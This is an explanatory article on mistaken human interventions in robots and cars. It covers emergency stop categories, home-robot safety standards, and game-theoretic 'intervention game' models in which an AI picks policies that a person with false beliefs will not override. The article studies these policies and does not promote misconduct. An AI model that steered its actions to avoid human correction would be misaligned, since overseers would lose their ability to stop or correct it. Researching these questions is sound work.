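30 × 9.8 × 0.1 / 1.2 ≈ 25 newtons

which is the weight of a 2.5 kg bag of potatoes. A good controller leans or takes a step to recover, but the step may land on the dog. An owner who tugs the robot's arm away from a candle may be right about the candle and not realise how little force it takes to unbalance the robot.

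**Redirecting a robot that is holding something hot or sharp.** If a resident calls a robot over while it is slicing bread, it may bring the blade towards her if it takes the direct route. A robot with a competent planner would put the knife down or point it away from her. Someone who moves the robot's arm by hand bypasses that planning.

Taking a load from a robot can also cause trouble. Prather and Keller distinguish robots that compensate for a preset load from those that measure the load as they carry it. If someone tries to help a robot with a preset load by lifting a full pan out of its hands, its arms will still push up as if they were holding the pan, and they may jerk upwards.

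**Giving an unsafe instruction.** Suppose a pan of oil catches fire and the owner orders the robot to pour water on it. The owner and the robot share the goal of putting out the fire, but she is wrong about what water does to burning oil, so this is clearly a mistaken intervention. Whether the robot should refuse is a separate question. Prather and Keller warn that a humanlike body leads people to expect more understanding than the machine has, so an owner may also leave out a warning that she would give to a person. A robot that learns from its owner can repeat the mistake from one bad lesson every day.

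**Taking over remotely with a poor view.** A laundry basket can hide the floor from the robot's cameras, and steam can fog them. If the video also lags by 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second is 15 cm ahead of where the operator sees it. Tesla's three remote-driving crashes all happened at 9 mph or less, so low speed does not make up for a bad view.

NEO can blur the faces of people it interacts with, which protects them from a stranger watching through its cameras. If the operator also sees blurred faces, he may find it harder to tell whether someone has noticed the robot coming.

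### The three categories of stop

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for robot arms, and wenglor's *Stop Category* explains which ones a machine may use in an emergency.

| Category | What the machine does | Permitted as an emergency stop? |
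|---|---|---|
| 0: immediate power cut | Loses power at once and stops however it can | Yes |
| 1: controlled stop, then power cut | Comes to rest under control, then loses power | Yes |
| 2: controlled stop with power kept | Comes to rest under control and stays powered | No |

Even a factory arm may leave its programmed path when its power is cut suddenly, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. But an arm bolted to the floor will not fall over, and faulty software cannot move it again without power.

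Neither advantage carries over fully to a robot that has to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that cutting the robot's power could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because a walking robot may lock in a pose that can't keep it upright. Prather and Keller advise designers to assume that the robot will fall.

Some manufacturers have adapted the emergency stop to the machine, so an owner can't tell just by looking at a red button what it will do. The button described in ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* halts the drive motors but maintains torque so that the robot doesn't slide down a slope. On Rainbow Robotics' legged RBQ, the button puts every joint into a heavily damped mode, which should make the legs give way slowly. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the robot may need up to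 about a metre to stop on flat ground, and the recovery instructions account for a possible fall.

### A robot carrying hot soup

Suppose a two-legged robot the size of NEO is walking to the table at 0.5 metres per second with a bowl of hot soup. A dog wanders towards the robot. The robot has detected the dog and is about to go round it, but the owner thinks it hasn't seen the dog and presses stop.

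**An immediate power cut** makes the robot's legs give way. If the bowl falls freely from a height of 1 metre, it reaches the floor in √(2 × 1 / 9.8), or about 0.45 seconds, too fast for anyone to move away. The robot keeps its forward speed and probably falls towards the dog. Prather and Keller suggest, as one possible design, treating the area within a robot's own height as the zone it could fall into, and adjusting the zone's shape for the direction of travel. Here the zone extends about 1.65 metres, not counting the splash.

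In a controlled stop, a robot carrying soup finishes its step, puts both feet down and slows to a halt before its power is cut. As it slows, the surface of the soup tilts by a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravity. In a bowl 20 cm wide, a gentle deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared raises the soup at the front edge by 10 × 0.5 / 9.8, or about 0.5 cm, and the robot stops in 25 cm. A sharp deceleration of 3 metres per second squared stops it in about 4 cm but raises the soup by 3 cm, enough to spill from most bowls. Sloshing can roughly double both rises. The designer has to choose between protecting whoever is in front of the robot and protecting whoever is close enough for the soup to scald.

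Once the robot has stopped moving, the power goes off, and it may still fall over with the soup. To avoid this, it has to put the bowl down and then kneel or sit in a pose that needs no power. That might take ten seconds, and the motors keep running during that time even though the owner has pressed stop.

Prather and Keller's proposed scale of emergency behaviour shows what a better stop would require. At level 2, the robot curls up regardless of its surroundings, which would tip the soup over. At level 3, it looks around and plans a safe way down. At level 4, it always moves so that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby. To meet level 4 while carrying soup, a robot would have to keep its distance from people all the way to the table.

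In a **controlled stop with power kept**, the robot plants its feet, keeps balancing and holds the bowl level. The owner can then take the soup and move the dog. This is the best result in this scene, but it depends on the controller working properly. If the owner had pressed stop because the robot was thrashing about, the faulty software would still control its arms, which is a good reason not to rely on this kind of stop in an emergency.

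The choice of stop can decide whether the owner's intervention was mistaken. Take some invented scores, with −100 for a fall with hot soup and nothing for a short delay:

| What happens | Chance of a fall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot continues | 1 in 500 | −0.2 |
| Immediate power cut | nearly certain | about −100 |
| Controlled stop with power kept | 1 in 2,000 | −0.05 |

The owner presses the same button for the same reason, but her intervention is badly mistaken on one robot and slightly helpful on another. Her false belief about the dog hardly matters. Her serious mistake is believing that "stop" means "stand still", which she could believe even if she knew exactly where the robot was going. An AI that tries to predict a person's interventions therefore needs to estimate what that person thinks the controls do.

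Cutting the power can still be the right choice. If the robot had an even chance of pouring the soup over a child, an outcome scored at −1,000, letting it continue would have an expected score of −500. Cutting the power so that it falls away from the child would be much better, at −100.

### What the standards require

The current safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO, 2014), which ISO lists as last confirmed in 2020. It covers users of any age or capability, as well as pets and property where appropriate. ISO acknowledged in the text that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a collision has to be to cause pain or injury.

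Under the standard, makers are to minimise the risk that a robot will overturn or fall through failure or reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes a frightened owner pressing stop. However, Prather and Keller point out that the standard refers to stability tests for wheelchairs and does not address robots that balance themselves or take steps. Manufacturers who comply should also assess the risk of wrong autonomous decisions and mark every switch clearly, according to a consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, but a clearly marked stop button would not have warned the owner about the soup.

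ISO is preparing a replacement that covers service robots more broadly. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on power failure, stopping functions and instability while carrying loads. It also has clauses on using several command devices with one robot, which matters when a resident and a remote operator give different orders, and on unauthorised use, which matters when a child finds the controls. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

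A separate project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes robots whose travel a remote operator controls entirely. It also excludes household use, for which it points to ISO 13482, the published home standard, which does not currently address balancing. In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, an early stage at which the technical committee studies the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

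Writing such a standard is hard partly because engineers usually rate a safety function by how often it fails dangerously per hour, but a robot whose parts are all working can still fall because someone pushed it. Prather and Keller argue that designers also need success rates for whole behaviours, such as recovering from a push while carrying a load, and that no published standard yet contains tests for these. They note a common rule that "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A robot that kneels while holding a bowl of hot soup may well introduce one, even if kneeling prevents a worse fall.

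### Why the record is thinner than for cars

NHTSA sorted 467 Autopilot crashes by cause. Home robots have no comparable public record, and so few are in use that even a complete record would be short. Erikk Cass of iMerit estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them (reported in Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit sells data services to robot developers, so Cass has an interest in making this claim, but the small number of home robots makes it plausible.

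Car makers in the United States must individually report certain crashes involving driving automation, but there is no equivalent rule for household robots. General product-safety law may still require a manufacturer to report a dangerous defect. If a robot drops a pan because its owner stopped it, and nobody needs a doctor, the only record may be in the manufacturer's logs.

Data from self-driving cars are a poor substitute for data on home robots. Home robots move slowly, so most collisions should be milder than car crashes, but falls, hot liquids and knives cause injuries that have little to do with speed. Drivers have passed a test, while a visitor who intervenes may never have seen the robot before. Household tasks also vary much more than driving tasks. Investigators can compare thousands of similar lane changes, but they can learn little from a stop during vacuuming about stopping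 a robot that is carrying a full laundry basket on the stairs.

Home robots probably also make more errors than the best self-driving cars. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. As with cars, more frequent errors should reduce the share of overrides that are mistaken, but untrained users may override sound actions more often, which would raise it.

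Experiments can provide some of the information missing from incident reports, as driving simulators do for cars. For instance, they can let people step in before a robot arm picks up a wine glass. For robots already in homes, manufacturers would need to log who intervened and how, what the robot was holding, whether it was standing on one foot or two, which kind of stop followed, and what it had planned to do next, which is required for a counterfactual replay.

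## Modelling the AI and the person as two players with one reward

A driver may take the wheel from a car that was coping without help, and an owner may stop a robot that had already detected a dog. Both act on what they expect to happen next. An AI that can predict those expectations can work out which of its actions are likely to lead to an override, and choose differently. In 2017, Dimitrakakis and colleagues modelled this mathematically as a game between two players, the AI and the person, who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works.

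### The multi-view decision process

The model is called a *multi-view decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a probability for each starting state, a reward function ρ and a discount factor γ. It also has two world models, μ₁ for the AI and μ₂ for the person. In both, the next state can depend on either player's action. The games that theorists usually study have only one set of transition probabilities, which both players accept.

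At each step the players see the same state, act at the same moment and receive the same reward. If the AI follows policy π₁ and the person follows π₂, player i expects a total of

uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = Eᵢ[ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + γ²ρ(s₃) + …]

where Eᵢ is the average according to world model μᵢ. Since the AI's model is correct by assumption, u₁ is what the pair will really get on average, while u₂ is only what the person thinks they will get.

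The AI moves first by committing to a policy for the whole period. The person sees that policy and then picks the response that is best by her own model. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. In the standard example, a firm fixes how much it will produce before its competitor decides (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before moving.

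Dimitrakakis and colleagues present a driver's best response to the AI as the end point of gradual adaptation, so she need not solve an optimisation problem while driving. The assumption of a best response therefore suits a commuter in her second year with the car better than a visitor who has just started using a home robot.

The AI must find the π₁ that maximises u₁(π₁, B(π₁)). Here B(π₁) is the person's response to π₁, which is the π₂ that maximises u₂. The AI needs the world model μ₂ to predict what she will do and μ₁ to predict the outcome. A naive AI uses μ₁ for both, so it expects her to go along with a plan that she may think is reckless.

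### The intervention game

Shared control with an override is a special case, which Dimitrakakis and colleagues call an *intervention game*. The person can do nothing, or she can choose an action that replaces the AI's. If she intervenes, the AI's action has no effect on the next state, and the players' shared reward falls by c, the intervention cost. Without that cost, the person might prefer to drive all the time and ignore the AI.

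Any decision problem for a single agent can become an intervention game. The designer gives the person the same list of actions as the AI, adds "do nothing", and subtracts a penalty c from the shared reward whenever the person does anything else. A company that has already modelled its robot's task therefore needs to add only the penalty for an override and the person's world model, though both are hard to measure.

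The person's world model includes the results of her own actions. For the owner who stopped the robot with the soup, "stop" almost certainly leaves the robot upright and the bowl full in μ₂, but in μ₁ it may make the robot fall. Mistakes about what a button does enter the model in the same way as mistakes about traffic.

Some forms of shared control are not intervention games. When a car blends the driver's command with its own, or a robot asks a question and acts on the answer, the AI's action still affects what happens. The general multi-view decision process can represent these cases because it lets the next state depend on both players' actions.

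### An example with three lanes

Suppose a car must choose a lane for one highway trip. The numbers here are invented. Arriving scores 10 by the fast lane, 8 by the middle lane and 5 by the slow lane, and a crash scores −100 in any lane. The true chance of a crash is 1 per cent in the fast lane, 0.4 per cent in the middle and 0.1 per cent in the slow lane. The driver believes all three risks are ten times higher. An override lowers the score by 1.

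For the fast lane, the true expected value and the driver's estimate are:

True: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.90

Driver's: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−100) = −1.00

The same calculation for the other lanes gives:

| Lane | True value | Value by the driver's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.90 | −1.00 |
| Middle | 7.57 | 3.68 |
| Slow | 4.90 | 3.95 |

The driver likes the slow lane best. If she has to override the car to get there, she expects a reward of 3.95 − 1 = 2.95, so she will accept any plan she values at 2.95 or more.

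A naive AI takes the fast lane, because that would be best if the driver agreed about the risks. But she values the fast lane at −1, so she overrides the car and moves to the slow lane. The true reward is then 4.90, minus a penalty of 1 for overriding, which leaves 3.90. Her mistaken intervention loses 4.00 before the penalty and 5.00 with it.

An obedient AI takes the slow lane from the start and gets a reward of 4.90. Its car drives where the naive AI's car ends up, but the person doesn't have to grab the wheel. So an AI can do better by respecting a person's false belief than by ignoring it, even when it knows the belief is false.

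The middle lane is better than either. The driver values it at 3.68 and the slow lane at 3.95, but she leaves the car alone because the difference of 0.27 is smaller than the override penalty of 1. The true result is 7.57. With this guiding policy, the AI gives up 1.33 compared with an undisturbed run in the fast lane, but avoids an override that would have reduced the result by far more.

The driver overrides when she estimates that the AI's choice is worse than the one she prefers by more than the penalty for stepping in. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, derive the same rule for longer tasks when the person is "machine-optimistic", meaning she assumes that after this step the machine will act as she would.

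Under this rule, the driver would reject the middle lane too if the penalty for an override were below 0.27, and the AI could do no better than to obey her or to use the middle lane part of the time. She would accept only the slow lane if there were no penalty, and would tolerate even the fast lane if it were 4.95 or more. A manufacturer could get the highest score in this example by making the wheel very hard to turn, but that would also deter her from correcting a real error.

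### Committing to a mixture of lanes

The AI can do slightly better than the middle lane by choosing at random. Suppose it commits to taking the fast lane with probability p and the middle lane otherwise, and the driver has to decide whether to override before she knows which lane it will be. She values the mixture at

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 3.68 = 3.68 − 4.68p

and tolerates it as long as this is at least 2.95. The largest p that satisfies her is 0.73/4.68, or about 15.6 per cent. The true value is then 0.156 × 8.90 + 0.844 × 7.57, or about 7.78. Mixing the fast lane with the slow lane instead would let the car go fast about 20 per cent of the time, but it would get only 5.70.

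Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture is different from choosing at random and then showing the other player the result. If the driver sees which lane was drawn, she accepts the middle lane and overrides the fast one, and the average falls to about 7.00, less than always taking the middle lane would give. On a real road she can usually see which lane the car is in, so the mixture makes more sense for a person who has to decide in advance. An owner leaving for work, for example, might choose between a robot's normal cleaning routine, which sometimes includes the glass shelf, and a timid mode that never leaves the floor.

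The commitment also has to be binding. Once the driver has agreed to leave the car alone, the fast lane is best by the true numbers, so the AI would gain by breaking its promise. A driver who expected this would override from the start, and both would get 3.90. Conitzer makes the same point about a small game in which the leader gets 1 if both players move at once, 2 by committing to a single action and almost 2.5 by committing to a mixture. Announcing the action without being bound to it achieves nothing, because the other player knows that the leader would rather do something else.

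Even a binding mixture is fragile. At 15.6 per cent the driver is exactly indifferent between tolerating the car and overriding it, and if she overrides, the result drops from 7.78 to 3.90. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in a game with randomly drawn payoffs, the leader's best commitment is almost certain to be either a single action with a safe margin or a mixture at which the follower has an equally good reply that hurts the leader. The lane game's payoffs are not random, but its best mixture is of the second kind.

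Dimitrakakis and colleagues guard against this by assuming that the person settles ties in the way that is worst for the AI. The tied responses are equally good by the person's model, but one may be much worse by the true model. Under this assumption, the AI has to stay slightly below 15.6 per cent. At 15 per cent it gets 7.77, so staying just below the limit hardly reduces its reward.

The retreat doesn't help much if the AI has misjudged the driver's beliefs. If she in fact overestimates the risks elevenfold, she will tolerate the fast lane only 7.5 per cent of the time and will override a mixture that uses it 15 per cent of the time. That mixture gains 0.20 over the middle lane if she doesn't override it and loses 3.67 if she does, so it is worth trying only if the chance of an override is below about 5 per cent. For a real car, the middle lane would be the sensible choice.

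### Why a guiding policy is never worse than a naive one

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a simple ordering, which holds for every multi-view decision process:

joint optimum ≥ best guiding policy ≥ naive policy

The *joint optimum* is the best result that any pair of policies could achieve if the AI chose the person's actions as well as its own. In the lane example, the three values are 8.90, 7.78 and 3.90.

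The joint optimum is at least as good as the result of the best guiding policy because it is the best result over all pairs of policies, and the AI's guiding policy and the person's response to it are one such pair. The second inequality holds because the best guiding policy gives the best true result, after the person's real response, of all the policies that the AI could commit to, and the naive policy is one of them.

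Guidance can't do worse than obedience either, because obeying the person is also on the list. Obedience itself can do better or worse than naivety. In the lane example it does better, by 1.00. But if the driver overestimated the risks only fourfold, she would prefer the middle lane and still tolerate the fast one. The naive AI would then get 8.90 and an obedient AI 7.57.

If the person's world model is correct, all three values are the same. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) proves this for a game with a shared reward and one agreed set of transition probabilities. The AI can commit to its half of the joint optimum. The person could respond with her half, so whatever she picks must be at least as good. So when a perfectly rational person shares the AI's goal, any loss comes from the difference in beliefs.

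### How much a naive policy can lose

The ordering leaves open how large the gaps are. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore also prove a limit on the loss from naivety. With rewards between 0 and 1, the naive policy falls short of the joint optimum by at most

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

The term ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ measures how far apart the two world models are. For a given state and pair of actions, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next state. A driver who puts the risk of a crash at 10 per cent when it is 1 per cent is wrong by 0.09 about the crash and by 0.09 about arriving safely, which makes 0.18. The formula uses the largest such total over all states and pairs of actions, which cannot exceed 2.

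The 2 in the formula comes from an argument in Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) about a single agent that plans with an inaccurate model. Suppose the person misjudges the value of any response by at most e. At worst, she undervalues the response the AI would choose by e and overvalues the one she picks instead by e, so her choice is at most 2e worse than the AI's.

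The rest of the formula is a limit on e. Rewards of at most 1 per step can add up to no more than 1/(1 − γ), so roughly that much is at stake each time she gets a probability wrong. She can repeat the error at every step, and with discounting a long task counts as about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so this factor appears twice.

The simulations in the 2017 paper use γ = 0.95. The largest possible total reward is then 1/0.05 = 20, and the bound on the naive policy's loss is 760 times the difference between the models. The bound reaches 20 when the difference is about 0.026, which corresponds to misjudging one probability by 1.3 percentage points. Above that difference, the bound is uninformative because the policy cannot lose more than 20 anyway. If a long journey involved the lane example's difference of 0.18, the bound would be 137.

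In general, the bound is informative only if the models differ by less than (1 − γ)/(2γ). This threshold is 0.5 for a very short-sighted task with γ = 0.5, and about 0.005 when γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr explain why bounds of this type grow so large. The usual proof counts a fresh error in full at every step, even after the two predictions have drifted so far apart that they can't disagree any further. At 0.18 per step, the count passes the maximum of 2 on the twelfth step. They replace it with the share of probability on which the two models still agree, which shrinks by a constant fraction each step and never falls below zero. With identical rewards, their limit on e is

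1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖/2))

They also prove that no smaller limit on e is possible. Doubling it gives a better bound for the naive policy:

| Difference between the models | 2017 bound | Twice Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 12.9 |
| 0.18 | 137 | 25.2 |

Both columns are for γ = 0.95, where the largest possible loss is 20. The newer bound remains informative up to a difference of about 0.105, four times as far as the old one. It is still uninformative for a driver who thinks that a 1 per cent risk is 10 per cent.

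The formula contains only the largest disagreement anywhere, a deeper problem that a better proof can't fix. A driver may be very wrong about black ice on a route that never freezes, or overestimate a risk fourfold and still not intervene. Neither error reduces the reward, but both enlarge the bound.

### Influence

Dimitrakakis and colleagues try to do better by measuring *influence*, the most a player can shift the probabilities of the next state by changing action. They measure it on the same scale from 0 to 2, and they distinguish a player's actual influence, calculated with μ₁, from the influence the person perceives, calculated with μ₂.

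For example, a robot carrying laundry can cross a rug or go round it. It slips 20 per cent of the time on the rug and 1 per cent on the bare floor, but its owner thinks the figures are 2 and 1 per cent. If the only outcomes are a delivery and a fall, the robot's actual influence is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, and the influence its owner perceives is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The robot can avoid the rug without giving her any reason to react.

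Their one result that guarantees a gain from guidance relies on this difference. Suppose the person has settled on a response to the naive policy, and a different AI policy would do better against that response. The AI can move part of the way towards the better policy without changing her response, provided she clearly prefers that response to her alternatives. The guaranteed gain grows with the ratio of the policy change's actual effect to its perceived effect.

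The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the lane example, even though guidance nearly doubles the score there. The driver responds to the naive policy by overriding it, and once she does, the AI's choice of lane makes no difference, so no other policy does better against that response. The theorem can help in longer tasks where the person intervenes only in some states and the AI can act usefully in the others.

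Influence also gives a refined limit on the loss, which depends on how far the person's response departs from the one the AI wanted. This limit is correctly zero when the driver overestimates a risk but lets the car carry on. If she overrides the car, the limit can be even looser than the original one. Changing lanes leads to an almost entirely different set of outcomes, so its influence is nearly 2 even if the lanes are almost equally safe. At γ = 0.95, an override like the one in the lane example gives a limit of about 1,500, although the loss can be at most 20.

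Two of the three published reviews of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues raised doubts of this kind. One reviewer couldn't tell how tight the results were, and another couldn't tell whether the bounds were non-trivial. The bounds are uninformative for most cars and robots, so a designer who wants to know how much naivety reduces the reward will have to calculate or simulate it for the particular task.

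### What the model assumes

The AI's world model has to be correct. If the driver's figures were correct instead, choosing the middle lane would be a mistake, but only by 0.27, because she would override any choice she thought was more than 1 worse than the slow lane.

The AI also has to know the person's world model and her cost of overriding. The ordering result depends on this knowledge, because an AI that predicts her response wrongly may choose a policy far from the top of the list. However, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments in which the AI helped despite having an inaccurate idea of the person's world model.

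In the lane example, the driver tolerates the middle lane over a wide range of errors, from overestimating the risks by a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of about 12. Below 1.5, she overrides the AI and moves into the fast lane. Up to a factor of about 4.5, she would have accepted the fast lane from the start, so an AI that planned for a tenfold error would give up 1.33 in reward unnecessarily.

The person also has to see which policy the AI has committed to. Çelikok and colleagues object that people can often observe what a machine is doing without knowing its whole policy, and that a designer may be unable to make a person wait for the machine to commit. In their version, the machine proposes one action, the person sees it, and she either allows it or takes a penalty to replace it. The middle-lane policy works equally well under these rules, but the random mixture loses its advantage, which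 is another reason to prefer policies that don't depend on chance.

Finally, the AI and the person must actually share the same reward. As with the driver who kept her car off the tree's roots, behaviour alone may not reveal whether they do. A second driver on the highway might know the true risks but score a crash at −1,000 instead of −100. She would value the fast, middle and slow lanes at −0.10, 3.97 and 4.00. Like the driver in the lane example, she would override the fast lane, move to the slow lane and tolerate the middle one. But she would not be mistaken, and an AI that treated her caution as the result of a false belief would be working against her wishes.

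Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player game, including one in which the players have opposed goals, can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process with a single reward. Roughly, the rewriting replaces two people who want different outcomes with two people who want the same reward but disagree about which outcome leads to it. Because the model can represent opposed goals in this way, a designer needs some other evidence that the goal is shared before using the model to justify guidance.

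A person's goals can also change along the way. Çelikok and colleagues describe someone who asks her car to take her to a vegan restaurant but will take control if it passes close to a doughnut shop, and regret it later. The car can avoid the shop with a detour that adds two steps, which she allows because saving two steps isn't worth an override. Most people would call this help, because she asked for the vegan restaurant. The detour would be harder to defend if she had changed her mind about dinner.

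### When the AI is unsure of the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known model of a person and a machine with one reward, which has the same name as the paper. In this model the robot lacks information, rather than the person. Both players agree about how the world works, but only the person knows the goal, and the robot has to infer it from what she does.

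| | Multi-view decision process | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What one player doesn't know | The person has a false world model | The robot doesn't know the reward |
| What the AI can learn from an override | What the person believes | What the person wants |
| Who adjusts to the other's ignorance | The AI, by choosing actions she will tolerate | The person, by choosing actions that teach |

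Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with office supplies. A person can make two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

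Researchers now often call these problems *assistance games*. They remain hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one human action can resolve the robot's uncertainty about the goal, which makes an exact solution practical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that let the person and the assistant learn near-optimal policies over many rounds.

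Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also show that a person may be unable to correct a robot that reads her actions too literally. In their block-building task, the robot assumes the person places each block as though she were working alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no block she places will stop it from completing that shape. She can correct a robot that treats her placement as a deliberate signal.

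An AI built on one of these models can badly misread a person who fits the other. When an owner stops her robot from picking up a wine glass, a robot designed to learn goals may conclude that she wants the glass left on the table. If the robot is designed to allow for false beliefs, it may instead conclude that she expects it to drop the glass, and look for a way to clear the table that she will tolerate.

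## Computing the AI's policy and testing it in simulation

The driver in the lane example faced a single choice, so a few lines of arithmetic found the AI's best policy. Most tasks involve many choices in a row, and a person deciding whether to step in now also considers what the AI will do later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues handle such tasks by backward induction, a standard method that starts at the last step and works back to the first.

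### The algorithm

The algorithm needs the task's rewards, both world models and a fixed number of steps.

1. Start at the last step. Nothing comes afterwards, so the value of the future is zero for both players.
2. For every state and every pair of actions, calculate what each player expects to gain from that step onwards.
3. For each action the person could take, including doing nothing, find the probabilities over the AI's own actions that give the highest true value while making that action the person's best choice in her own eyes.
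4. Keep the option with the highest true value, and record what the state is now worth to each player.
5. Go back one step and repeat.

The calculation at step 2 is

Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = ρ(s) + γ Σ μᵢ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) Vᵢ(s′)

where a₁ is the AI's action, a₂ is the person's, and Vᵢ(s′) is the value that player i expects from the next state, s′. The sum covers all possible next states. In an intervention game, the reward also includes the penalty for an override.

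Programmers need to be careful about which copy of Dimitrakakis and colleagues' paper they use, because the formula for the players' values differs between copies. The conference version has μᵢ, so each player's values come from that player's own world model. A copy on a Harvard website has the AI's model, μ₁, for both players. This must be a misprint, because a few lines earlier the same copy uses the person's model, μ₂, to predict her action. If μ₁ were used for both players, their values would be identical, the person would agree with every plan, and the algorithm would return the naive policy.

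### One linear programme with the lane numbers

Step 3 is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all sums of unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. Standard software solves small ones almost instantly.

In the lane example, let f, m and s be the probabilities that the AI takes the fast, middle and slow lanes. To get the driver to do nothing, the AI solves:

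maximise 8.90f + 7.57m + 4.90s

subject to −1.00f + 3.68m + 3.95s ≥ 2.95

with f + m + s = 1 and no probability below zero

The first line uses the true values and the second uses the driver's values. The 2.95 is what she expects from overriding the car and moving to the slow lane. Similar limits apply to overriding into the middle lane (2.68) and the fast lane (−2.00), but any plan that meets the 2.95 limit also meets those.

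The algorithm solves one such programme for each of her four possible actions:

| Action the AI tries to induce | Can it be her best choice? | Highest true value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes, with f = 15.6% and m = 84.4% | 7.78 |
| Override into the slow lane | Yes, for example if f = 100% | 3.90 |
| Override into the middle lane | No, she would rather override into the slow lane | None |
| Override into the fast lane | No, for the same reason | None |

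It keeps the 7.78 and records that the driver values this state at 2.95.

The linear programme assumes that the driver does nothing when she is indifferent, so a designer should raise the 2.95 limit slightly to leave a margin.

In a simpler version of the algorithm, the AI never randomises. It predicts her response to each lane and chooses the lane with the best result, which here is the middle lane at 7.57.

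### Why the result is only approximate

Suppose the trip starts one step earlier, at a junction where the car can either join the highway or take a country road. The country road has no crash risk and scores 3.9. The driver can change the route by tapping the screen, which lowers the score by only 0.1. For simplicity, the AI doesn't randomise and there is no discounting.

The algorithm plans the highway first and picks the middle lane, which has a true value of 7.57 but which the driver values at only 3.68. At the junction, she would therefore rather tap for the country road, which she values at 3.8 (3.9 minus 0.1 for the tap). The AI avoids the tap by taking the country road itself, and the result is 3.90.

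The AI could have done better by promising to stay in the slow lane. The driver values that lane at 3.95, so she would have let the car join the highway, and the true result would have been 4.90. But the algorithm fixes its highway policy before it considers the junction, and doesn't revise that policy afterwards. Even with randomising, the algorithm gets only about 4.31, while a binding promise to mix the middle and slow lanes would get 6.38.

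An obedient AI would also get 4.90, since the driver's preferred plan is to join the highway and keep to the slow lane. The best guiding policy always does at least as well as obedience, but this algorithm can do worse because it doesn't always find that policy.

One advantage of its policies is that they are "subgame perfect", as Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe them. At every step, the plan for the rest of the task is the best available, given how the person will respond. The AI therefore never has to keep an old promise that has become inconvenient, such as staying in the slow lane after the driver has let it onto the highway. This may suit a driver who cannot check such promises.

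The junction also shows why a good policy may depend on history. If the same car had started at a service station on the highway, it would have made no promise, and the middle lane would have been best. The car is in the same state either way, but the best lane depends on how it got there. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use their own example to prove that, in some tasks, no fixed rule for choosing actions based on the current state is best from every starting point.

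Planning for every history quickly becomes impractical as histories get longer. With ten possible states at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, where they design extra rewards to guide agents that are still learning. If there are only a few theories of how the agents learn, their method replaces the history with a running estimate of which theory is right.

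Finding the exact best policy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time as they grow. Letchford and others had already shown that finding the best commitment in stochastic games is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the multi-view problem is NP-hard too, by showing that a computer can quickly rewrite any two-player game as a multi-view decision process. A fast exact method for the multi-view problem would therefore also solve those games.

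Once the AI's policy is fixed, the person faces an ordinary decision problem that standard methods solve efficiently. The AI's problem is much harder because changing its action in one state can change her choices in many earlier ones, so it can't choose the best action for each state separately. With three lanes to choose from in each of 100 states, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible policies even without randomising.

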